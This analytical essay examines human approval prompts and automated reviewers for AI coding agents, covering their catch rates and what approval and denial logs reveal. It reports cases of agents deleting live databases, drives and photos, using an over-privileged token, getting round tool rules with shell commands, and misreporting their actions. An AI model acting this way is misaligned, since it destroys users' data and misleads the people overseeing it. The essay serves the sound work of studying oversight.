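The agent's software contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, so users were not the most common cause. Many reports had several causes. In 77 reports, a shell command got around a rule on the agent's built-in tools. For instance, an agent barred from opening a file with its file-reading tool can still print it with `cat`. Even perfect attention to permission prompts would have prevented only part of this harm.

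The study can't show how often prompts work, because a developer who denies a dangerous deletion has nothing to report. It also doesn't count the sessions that went well, so the 80 auto-approved cases don't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts.

### Commands that reveal little

For the 31 uninformative approvals, reading the prompt would not have been enough to judge the action. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine because many Python projects use a script of that name for installation. But the prompt would look the same if the script deleted a folder or sent a password to a stranger. To judge the command, the user would have to open the script and check every other file it runs.

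Long commands have the opposite problem. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt showed a shell script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. One of the answers the user could choose would also have saved an allow rule for `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

Some dangerous commands look harmless in the permission prompt, which limits how many a user can catch. If a quarter of dangerous commands look harmless, even a user who reads every word can catch at most three-quarters of them.

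### Two approved deletions

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses. He lost his live database after approving a command he understood well. He tells the story in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and Nolan (2026) reports the same main events for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that lists the cloud resources it controls in a "state file". The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. He was running Claude Code in bypass mode on a new laptop, where the list was empty, so Terraform began to create a second copy of his whole system. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, saw a plan for about a hundred, and stopped it.

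He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave the live system alone and show him the list first. He also brought the real state file from his old laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing, so Terraform's list now included the live system. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as quicker than removing items one at a time, he agreed. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still had a hidden copy, which it took 24 hours to make available to him.

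Grigorev considered the proposal and found it sensible. The command was `terraform destroy` both before and after the state file changed, so he would have learned nothing new from a permission prompt showing it. Because he was in bypass mode, a decision log would list his settings as the source of the approval, and his "yes" would appear only in the chat. He doesn't blame the agent for running a command he had approved. Afterwards he switched on deletion protection and began storing nightly backups separately from the database, which lowers the last term of the formula even if he approves commands carelessly.

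The other case concerns Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua, the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. NDTV reports that a folder with 15 years of family photos then disappeared. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes a screenshot in which Claude wrote that its script had deleted the photo folder, mistaking it for a separate, empty one.

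The story rests on Davidov's own posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the incident to 7 February 2026 and lists it as alleged. Anthropic says that Cowork must get the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes files. If that protection was already in place, either the script deleted the photos without a separate prompt, or Davidov's permission for the temporary files covered the photos too. It's unclear from the accounts which happened. He got the photos back through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

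In both cases the approval step didn't stop the agent, and the data survived because a cloud provider had a copy that the owner hadn't known about.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared real sessions under manual and automatic review. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10:

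- **Severity.** A 0 is a reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.
- **Explicitness.** This measures how clearly the user had asked for the action.

At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

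This evidence is useful because the sessions were real work with real consequences. It doesn't establish that manual approval caused the extra harm, mainly because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If blocks by the automated reviewer often trigger one, auto mode would add many harmless sessions to the flagged group, and auto mode's percentage would fall. In the invented figures below, the two modes are equally safe, but the percentages match the published ones.

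| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions | 159 | 417 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The published gap could also be narrower than the true one if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions under manual approval.

The grading may favour auto mode as well. In Manual mode, a user can give a short instruction and settle the details by answering prompts. In auto mode, the reviewer checks actions against the request, so the user has a reason to spell out what is allowed. The same wanted action could then count as explicitly requested in auto mode and as unrequested in Manual mode. Anthropic doesn't report whether the grading model treated an approved prompt as a request, and the answer would make a large difference.

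Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work under manual approval, and mistakes in that work are more likely to reach severity 7. Auto mode doesn't support some older models, so the agents being compared may also have run different models. A session under manual approval can also have broad allow rules that let a harmful action run without a prompt.

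Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. A better comparison would assign the mode at random. It would be easier to use the change of default in August 2026. Anthropic could count serious harm per 1,000 sessions, flagged or not, just before and just after the change, among users who had never chosen a mode.

### What a logged approval seems to prove

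A rubber-stamped approval leaves the same record as a careful one, so someone relying on that record later may mistake it for informed consent. At the earlier base rate of 0.1% and the testers' catch rate, an approved command still has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. An auditor who assumed that users catch 99% of dangerous commands would estimate 0.001%, about 86 times too low.

Granting an agent permission can also formally settle who was responsible for what it did. In December 2025, an outage hit an AWS service that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and re-create" the environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and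 that any developer tool could have had the same problem. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can choose a bad action that its access rights allow. But a log of access rights would record only an authorised account taking an authorised action. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

A user's settings can permit a command that the user never agreed to in conversation. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a Greek photographer who was using Google's coding agent in Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking. While trying to clear a project's cache, the agent wiped his whole D drive. He asked whether he had ever given it permission to do that, and it answered that he had not. That was true in the ordinary sense, but by using Turbo mode he had allowed every command in advance.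 He accepted part of the blame and said Google shared it for providing no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

An approval can also mislead the agent, because it doesn't show whether the user read the prompt. A model that treats the approval as a statement of what the user wants may propose bolder actions of the same kind, even if the user clicked only to let it carry on.

The problem grows when software learns from past choices. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver and not a preference. Recall the inattentive users in the earlier example, who would refuse 100 of 1,000 commands if they judged them all but actually deny 30. Compare two systems by how often they match those users' recorded answers:

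| System | Matches the users' answers | Unwanted commands it lets run |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97% | 100 |
| Denies exactly the 100 unwanted commands | 93% | 0 |

A developer who picked the system with the higher score would choose the one that approves everything, including the 30 commands that the users had stopped.

### Is a weak barrier better than none?

The argument for keeping prompts is that stopping even one dangerous command in seven is worthwhile if the harm is bad enough. Over a year of 250 working days, the developer in the illustration would see 25,000 prompts, 25 of them for dangerous commands, and would stop three or four of those at the testers' catch rate. At five seconds each, the prompts would take about 35 hours a year, or roughly ten hours for each dangerous command stopped. At the 46% catch rate, that falls to about three hours. Ten hours of work is well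 worth it to save a live database, but not to save a build folder that the agent can regenerate in minutes. These estimates also leave out the time lost when prompts break a developer's concentration.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an incident with no confirmation step. An agent was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, when it ran into a problem with its login details and used an access token with wider powers than the token's purpose required. A single request deleted the company's data and the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the most recent restore point was months old. On the testers' figures, a prompt would have had about a one-in-seven chance of preventing this. The chance might be higher for a deletion unrelated to the task, or lower if the prompt showed only a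 web request with a long identifier.

Defenders of human oversight can also point out that users step in without prompts. Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more but also interrupt more often. Grigorev's session shows how much interrupting depends on timing. He stopped the creation of a hundred duplicate resources partway through because he saw the plan and the work took a while. He also saw `terraform destroy` run and let it continue because he still believed it was safe. At PocketOS, one request did all the damage, so there was no later step to interrupt.

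Anthropic found that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, yet it advises reviewing high-stakes changes in person. The advice is consistent with the finding if attention depends on the number of prompts. Someone who reviews five changes to a live system in a day knows that each could do damage, unlike a tester who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

Prompts that catch few dangerous commands can also make matters worse if people rely on them. At the testers' catch rate, prompts cut the number of dangerous commands that run by 13.6%. A user who feels protected might skip a backup or give the agent access to a live system. If that raised lasting harm per dangerous command by more than 16%, the user would be worse off than someone who worked without prompts and took more care elsewhere. At a 46% catch rate, the increase would have to exceed 85%. Neither Anthropic nor Zhong and colleagues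 measured whether people with prompts take fewer other precautions.

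## Can approval prompts be changed so that people judge them better?

In August 2026, Yan tested one way of showing people fewer prompts, and those who saw fewer let more overreach through, although fewer prompts should lead to better decisions if attention falls as prompts multiply. Other designs change when the prompt appears, what it says, or what the user has to do before answering. A person still decides in all of them, but each design also changes what a denial means.

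Companies already ship some of these designs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 production systems up to April 2026:

| Security mechanism | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets boundaries, such as folders and network access | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| The user approves actions as they come up | 5 | 15 of 21 |
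| Somebody writes rules in advance | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Somebody labels data sources as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 of 21 |
| A model checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 of 21 |

The last zero is debatable, because Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, does something very similar. Wang and colleagues also found no production system with "risk-adaptive approval", where the software estimates each action's risk and asks only about the risky ones. A research prototype called RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests, with a 2% loss of usefulness. Claude Code's list of harmless commands is a much cruder version of risk-adaptive approval, since it doesn't estimate each action's risk.

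### Sandboxes and plans

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts without relying on the user's attention, but it doesn't stop an agent from taking actions there that the user didn't authorize, such as deleting a project's uncommitted files.

The boundary also tends to widen as users click "always allow" or authorise a whole session. Wang and colleagues counted only two of the 21 systems that offered any way to narrow the permission again. They blame an over-broad sandbox for a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during development work.

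A sandbox, like an allow rule for routine commands, mostly removes prompts for harmless actions, so the denial rate will probably rise even if the agent behaves as before. People may also become less attentive, as three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they do in a controlled environment. That is sensible for commands inside the sandbox, but risky if people are also less attentive to requests to leave it.

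Plan approval replaces many small questions with one about the direction of the work, which is what developers say they object to most often. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so many of them engage with the question. But approval covers only what the plan mentions. A developer can't tell from a step called "reset the test data" that the agent will empty a database whose records they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do.

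A developer can learn more about the agent's approach from a rejected plan than from a denied command, but less about any single step, because one "no" covers the whole plan unless the user adds a comment.

### Rules written in advance

Yan designed a system for people who can't read shell commands. Users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A language model reads each tool's description and assigns the tool to a category, so one rule can cover many services.

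To test the idea, Yan recruited US adults online and excluded anyone who worked in software. The 113 people in the analysis supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking an airport ride that the user had requested. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

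- **Per-action approval** (34 people). The participant decided on all 18 actions.
- **Model screening** (44 people). A model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **User-written rules** (35 people). The participant set the four rules and then answered prompts only for categories marked "ask". Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

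| | Per-action approval | Model screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model screening (3.2 to 25.8).

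The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, participants approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

"Ask" is a reasonable choice for a category such as spending, which included both the requested airport ride and the unrequested lounge pass, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action that day was overreach. They wrote the rule without knowing which actions would follow.

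It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more when a prompt appeared. Their "never" and "allow" rules had filtered out some prompts, but that can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions ran under this design, with or without a prompt, against 40.3% under per-action approval. The number of prompts can't explain it either, since the model-screening group saw about as many. Perhaps people who had set limits assumed that any action they were asked about was within those limits, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

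People may also have welcomed some of the overreach they approved. In the per-action group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates at the prompt are 32% for per-action approval and 61% for user-written rules, so the gap remains.

Yan registered the outcomes, exclusions and main statistical models before collecting the data. Two registered predictions failed. Rules did not reliably save time compared with per-action approval, and they did not match people's earlier stated preferences better than model screening did. Overreach blocking was also a registered outcome, but Yan added its strictest test afterwards, correcting for six comparisons at once. Under that test, the difference between rules and per-action approval remained significant (p = 0.009), but the difference between rules and model screening did not (p = 0.068).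 The counts of chosen rules and hand approvals are exploratory and describe this sample rather than testing a registered prediction.

Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was already 25.0 points in the initial random sample, so the later recruits did not create it. That sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

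The experiment also assumed that the software always put an action in the right category. In a separate test of the model that assigns the categories, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone, so the experiment also shows how much a permission design can change the signal developers get from denials. Denials of overreach made up 23% of all prompts under per-action approval, 38% under model screening and 17% under user-written rules. A developer who saw only those figures might wrongly attribute the differences to the agent.

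### Software that learns when to ask

Yan suggests that software could turn repeated answers into a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts itself after each answer without asking the user to confirm the change.

Hedwig first checks fixed limits, such as a ban on editing production settings. It then scores the proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity, the model's stated confidence, and the user's past approvals and denials of similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 require the user's approval. Each answer adjusts the scoring weights, so five approvals of edits to one file make a prompt for that file less likely.

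The evaluation used simulated developers and two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. A separate model judged that a cautious developer would want to be consulted on four of the edits. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code had written instructions to consult the developer on such changes, and it asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer, who did not need to be consulted, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never asked. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each condition ran only once.

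Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins, even if the user approved without thinking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts on average. Someone who approves at that rate has about a 98% chance of approving at least 18 of any 20 prompts, so nearly all such users would qualify for fewer check-ins. Once the prompts stop, the software receives no more denials of those actions, and little remains to correct a wrong guess about the user's preference.

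Hedwig has some safeguards against this. It records how carefully the developer reviews changes, keeps asking about certain structural edits, and lets the developer withdraw trust from one area of the code. But it doesn't yet take into account whether a change can be undone.

High accuracy at predicting users' permission decisions is not very reassuring. Wang and colleagues cite a system that was 85.1% accurate, but users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so a system that always predicted "yes" would be 97% accurate on them.

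Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers train a model on approvals as evidence of success, and the model learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans because tired users accept them. They offer no experiment showing that this has happened.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. This is sensible if the evidence of reliability comes from outcomes, such as tests passed or actions that an auditor has checked. If it comes from past approvals, an agent can seem reliable because the user approved its actions without paying attention.

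### Checkpoints within a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when agents should ask for confirmation in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents that asked only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the start, searched for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking every step avoids this, but one participant would rather have done the work themselves than check that often.

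The team wrote a program that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j:

expected time = C + P × T(j) + Σ Pₘ × (Dₘ + Rₘ + T(m − 1))

C is the time one check takes, and P is the chance that every step since i was right. Pₘ is the chance that the first error was at step m, Dₘ is the time to find it, and Rₘ is the time to redo the work from there. T is the expected time still needed from a given step, and Σ sums over the possible locations of the first error. The program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

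The best schedule depends heavily on how long a check takes. In the team's shopping task, the agent takes eight steps, gets each one right 87.5% of the time, and needs 20 seconds to redo one. Suppose also that searching for an error takes 5 seconds per step, which is an invented figure. The expected time for checking, searching and redoing is then:

| The user checks | If a check takes 5 s | If a check takes 15 s |
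|---|---|---|
| After every step | 74 s | 166 s |
| After every two steps | 68 s | 120 s |
| After every four steps | 85 s | 117 s |
| Only at the end | 133 s | 154 s |

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent with planted errors. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

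This is good evidence about time but little evidence about safety. The formula assumes that a user who checks always notices an error, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and the eight people in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In the main study, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so they had good reason to look for one. The errors were also mistakes, such as using the wrong ingredient in a cooking game, rather than overreach. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could add compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

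A refusal at a checkpoint covers several steps, but the study's interface had users mark the first wrong one. A log of those marks would show where the agent first went wrong, which a denied command often doesn't.

### Clearer prompts and required reasons

Practitioners say they want prompts to state what an action does and whether the user can undo it. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. When Yan's participants were asked about each action, they blocked 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers denied 13.6% of dangerous commands. The clear wording may have helped, but overreach was also more frequent in Yan's study, at 7 of 18 prompts, compared with one planted command in about 50 for Anthropic's testers. Separating the effects of wording and frequency would take an experiment that showed one group the command and another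 group a description of what it does.

A plain description is only useful if it is true. The most frequent agent error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was listing one action but carrying out another. In one case, the agent listed 4 July as the date it had selected, but the screen showed 9 July. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Ordinary software could supply some facts without relying on the model, such as which files a deletion would remove and whether they are backed up. It would struggle with a command like `python3 setup.py`, whose effects depend on the script's contents.

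For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user cancels it. A cancellation would still show that the user objected, but if the action ran, the user might have agreed or might have been away from the desk.

Other proposals make the user think before answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options. They don't propose asking users to type a reason for every approval. At 20 seconds each, reasons would take less than two minutes a day for five prompts but 33 minutes for 100, and people answering 100 prompts would probably soon type the same words every time.

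Such a question might have helped Alexey Grigorev, who lost his live database after agreeing to `terraform destroy`. He assumed that Terraform's list contained only duplicates. Having to write that down might have led him to check the list, but he might just as easily have written it with complete confidence and not checked.

Mitchell and colleagues did not run an experiment. They cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI. Annoyed users may switch to bypass mode.

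Requiring users to give reasons for their decisions would make denials easier to interpret, as voluntary comments already do, but it would also change some decisions. To avoid typing, some people will approve commands if only denials need a reason, or deny harmless ones if only approvals do. Offering several options causes a different problem, because a user who picks a safer alternative may never record a denial of the dangerous one.

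### Prompts per task and overreach stopped

Only Yan measured both the number of prompts and the overreach that people stopped.

| Design | Prompts per task | Overreach stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 18.0 (Yan) | 59.6% |
| Model screening, with the user deciding the rest | 10.0 (Yan) | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 (Yan) | 39.6% |
| Learned check-ins | 4 to 6 per 11 edits, with simulated developers (Shukla and colleagues) | Not tested with people |
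| Scheduled checkpoints | More than the single check at the end (Zhou and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Sandbox, plan approval, prompts that state effects, required reasons | Not compared in these three experiments | Not compared in these three experiments |

On these figures, model screening looks like the best compromise. It removed 8 of 18 prompts and blocked 5.7 points less overreach, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups this small. However, the screening model in the experiment sent every overreach action to the user, and a less accurate model would let some run without the user seeing them.

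Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes is too unlike a developer's working day to test approval fatigue properly under any of the three designs. With hundreds of prompts, per-action approval might lose its lead. A longer test should also count the wanted actions that people refuse, since a design that blocked everything would stop all overreach. In Yan's experiment, 94% of the necessary actions went ahead under per-action approval and 97% under model screening.

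## What happens to the signal when a model approves instead of the user?

In Yan's model-screening design, a person still decided on the doubtful actions. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review send those to an automated reviewer too, so the user normally sees no approval prompt.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building a tool with an approach similar to Yan's, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and passed the sensitive ones to a person. According to Anthropic, he dropped the project when auto mode came out.

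### The switch during 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview for one plan, and the company opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. By late November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan and cloud provider, for customers running a recent version. The exceptions described earlier, such as scripted runs, still start in Manual mode.

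The change is also spreading beyond programming tools. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April but has kept it optional. As of September, for most tasks it still recommended the mode that asks the user, and users of its desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could choose it. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* at the end of April that Auto-review already accounted for most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app.

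Codex's reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, whereas Claude Code's checks most actions other than reading files and editing them inside the project folder. Any comparison of how often they block actions has to account for this difference.

### How few actions still reach the user

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, but they warn that the ratios depend on the task, environment and sandbox settings.

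| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which blocked them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which blocked them, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of these actions, but Auto-review did so for 3. The record therefore lacks the user's judgement, careful or not, of the other 717.

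The reviewer approves about as readily as people do. It approved 99% of the requests in the snapshot, and users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code. In OpenAI's separate usability test, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in March. This test treats the users' answers as correct, so a reviewer would score worse for blocking a dangerous command that a user had approved without checking. The distortion is probably small. If 0.09% of approved prompts are dangerous, as in the earlier illustration, such cases could explain at most about a tenth of the 0.9% on which the reviewer and the users disagreed.

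### What a block says about the agent

In Anthropic's first test results, published in March, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. The table applies those error rates to a hypothetical agent that proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and compares the results with those of users who deny 3% of prompts and catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. It assumes that every action would raise a prompt in Manual mode.

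| Of 10,000 actions, 10 dangerous | Users | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Other actions stopped | 299 | 40 |
| Dangerous share of everything stopped | 0.45% | 17% |

About 17 in 100 of the model reviewer's blocks involve dangerous behaviour, compared with fewer than one in 100 human denials. Although most of its blocks are mistaken, they are much more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than the human denials they replace.

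The result depends mostly on how rare dangerous actions are. Only 2% of blocks are correct if 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, compared with 68% if 1 in 100 is. The uncertainty about the 17% miss rate matters much less, since the share of correct blocks stays between 15% and 19% for miss rates from 9% to 30%. Some of the 40 blocks of "harmless" actions might also be correct, because Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the employees' actions were harmless.

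The reviewer's 40 refusals and the users' 299 are of different kinds. The reviewer makes a mistake when it blocks a harmless action that the user wanted, but a user who refuses a harmless action may have a good reason, such as a simpler approach or a change of plan. The reviewer checks only for danger and for actions beyond the request, so it has no reason to stop an agent that reinstalls every package to fix a typo. Nearly all of the 299 denials therefore disappear from the record, and the product loses its most direct evidence of which safe actions users don't want.

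The reviewer also has to guess what the user meant, whereas the user would have known what they had agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said amounted to consent.

Some blocks do reflect a user's objection. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block a push it would otherwise allow. But this works only for objections the user thought of in advance.

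### What the log records now

In October 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's decision log listed no separate label for the reviewer model. The model's blocks appeared under `config`, as did blocks by a deny rule.

Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, now adds a field called `classifier_verdict` to its own decision log. The table shows how the field separates the cases, using the descriptions in Anthropic's monitoring guide:

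| What happened | `decision` | `source` | `classifier_verdict` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approved the call | accept | config | allow |
| The reviewer blocked the call | reject | config | block |
| The reviewer gave no usable answer | reject | config | no_verdict |
| The check could not run or finish | reject | config | unavailable |
| A deny rule blocked the call | reject | config | absent |
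| The user chose "No" at a prompt | reject | user_reject | absent |

The guide refers readers to Claude Code's documentation for the meaning of each verdict, so Claude Code probably logs the field too. Older versions of the desktop app don't send it, so a company whose employees update at different times will have some blocks with a verdict and some without.

Two of the verdicts are technical failures. If the connection to the reviewer breaks, Cowork denies the call, so an analyst who counts every `reject` would mistake a network outage for worse behavior by the agent. A check that fails partway can also appear as `block`. The log can include the name of the rule behind a block, such as one against sending data outside the company, but omits it by default.

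### The break in the denial rate

Suppose that users would have denied 3% of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. Switching the reviewer on changes every way of counting refusals, although the agent proposes the same 10,000 actions:

| | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user answers | 720 | 3 |
| Refusals by the user | 22 | 0 to 3 |
| Blocks by the reviewer | 0 | 7 |
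| All refusals, as a share of the 10,000 actions | 0.22% | 0.07% to 0.10% |

A dashboard that counts all refusals would show them falling by more than half. The users' denial rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because it is now calculated from three answers. Estimating a 3% denial rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 answers. Collecting that many would require about 16,000 agent actions with manual approval and about 3.7 million with Auto-review.

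The prompts that remain in Claude Code also differ from the ones that went away. Claude Code asks the user again after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts, so chance almost never triggers this prompt. Usually, either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the reviewer doesn't know that the agent is contacting a server the user's company owns. Anthropic says that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the reviewer lacks such context. A user would refuse in the first case and approve in the second, so the denial rate at these prompts mainly reflects how often each case occurs.

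At the March error rate, false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions, so it mostly picks out very long sessions. Codex has no equivalent prompt. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it interrupts the agent's turn after three blocks in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

Users also add to the selection effect by choosing when to review calls themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the small-business software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live systems and checks those calls by hand. Zhou does the same before Claude posts comments on a colleague's code. Their denials therefore come from their most sensitive work, and probably from when they are paying the most attention. A denial from Kunsman today may be better evidence about the agent than one from 2025, but the two shouldn't be counted in the same trend.

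Software updates cause further breaks in the signal. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would have prompted the user and lets the agent continue. The same day, for customers who have turned telemetry off, Claude Code began asking the user about, or denying, certain calls it had previously sent to a built-in reviewer.

A company could continue its old series by leaving a small random sample of sessions in Manual mode. About 1,100 prompts a month would be enough for the precision above, but users in those sessions would have to put up with the prompts, and some would switch out of Manual mode. Claude Code logs mode changes, but starting a session in auto mode isn't a change, so the analyst would need a separate record of each session's starting mode.

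### Can the block rate take over?

The reviewer's block rate seems like a natural replacement for the denial rate. Gusto already uses a similar measure, and a team there found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May contained at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down.

False alarms could equally explain the figure, even if Gusto's agents behaved perfectly. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one false block. Kunsman says the blocks he saw made sense, which is some evidence against this, but he is one user in an article that promotes the product. A better test would be to read 100 of the blocked actions and count how many the user had wanted.

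The block rate also responds weakly to the agent's behaviour. With the March error rates and 10 dangerous actions in 10,000:

| Change | Block rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48% |
| The agent attempts twice as many dangerous actions | 0.57% |
| The reviewer blocks 0.5% of harmless actions instead of 0.4% | 0.58% |

A slightly stricter reviewer has about the same effect on the block rate as an agent that has become twice as dangerous. Since March, Anthropic has changed the model behind the reviewer and added kinds of action that it blocks. Customers can also lower the rate, because the reviewer treats a company's other code repositories and storage as untrusted until an administrator lists them as trusted. Comparing two agents by their block rates would require running both past the same version of the reviewer with the same settings.

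### The case for the reviewer

The makers argue that the old record came from a check that was already failing. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who respond to constant questions by turning off all restrictions, writing very broad allow rules, or approving commands they don't understand. In Anthropic's experiment, the model reviewer caught 89% of the planted commands, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Its flagged sessions also contained less serious unrequested harm than manually approved ones, although the comparison has the weaknesses described earlier.

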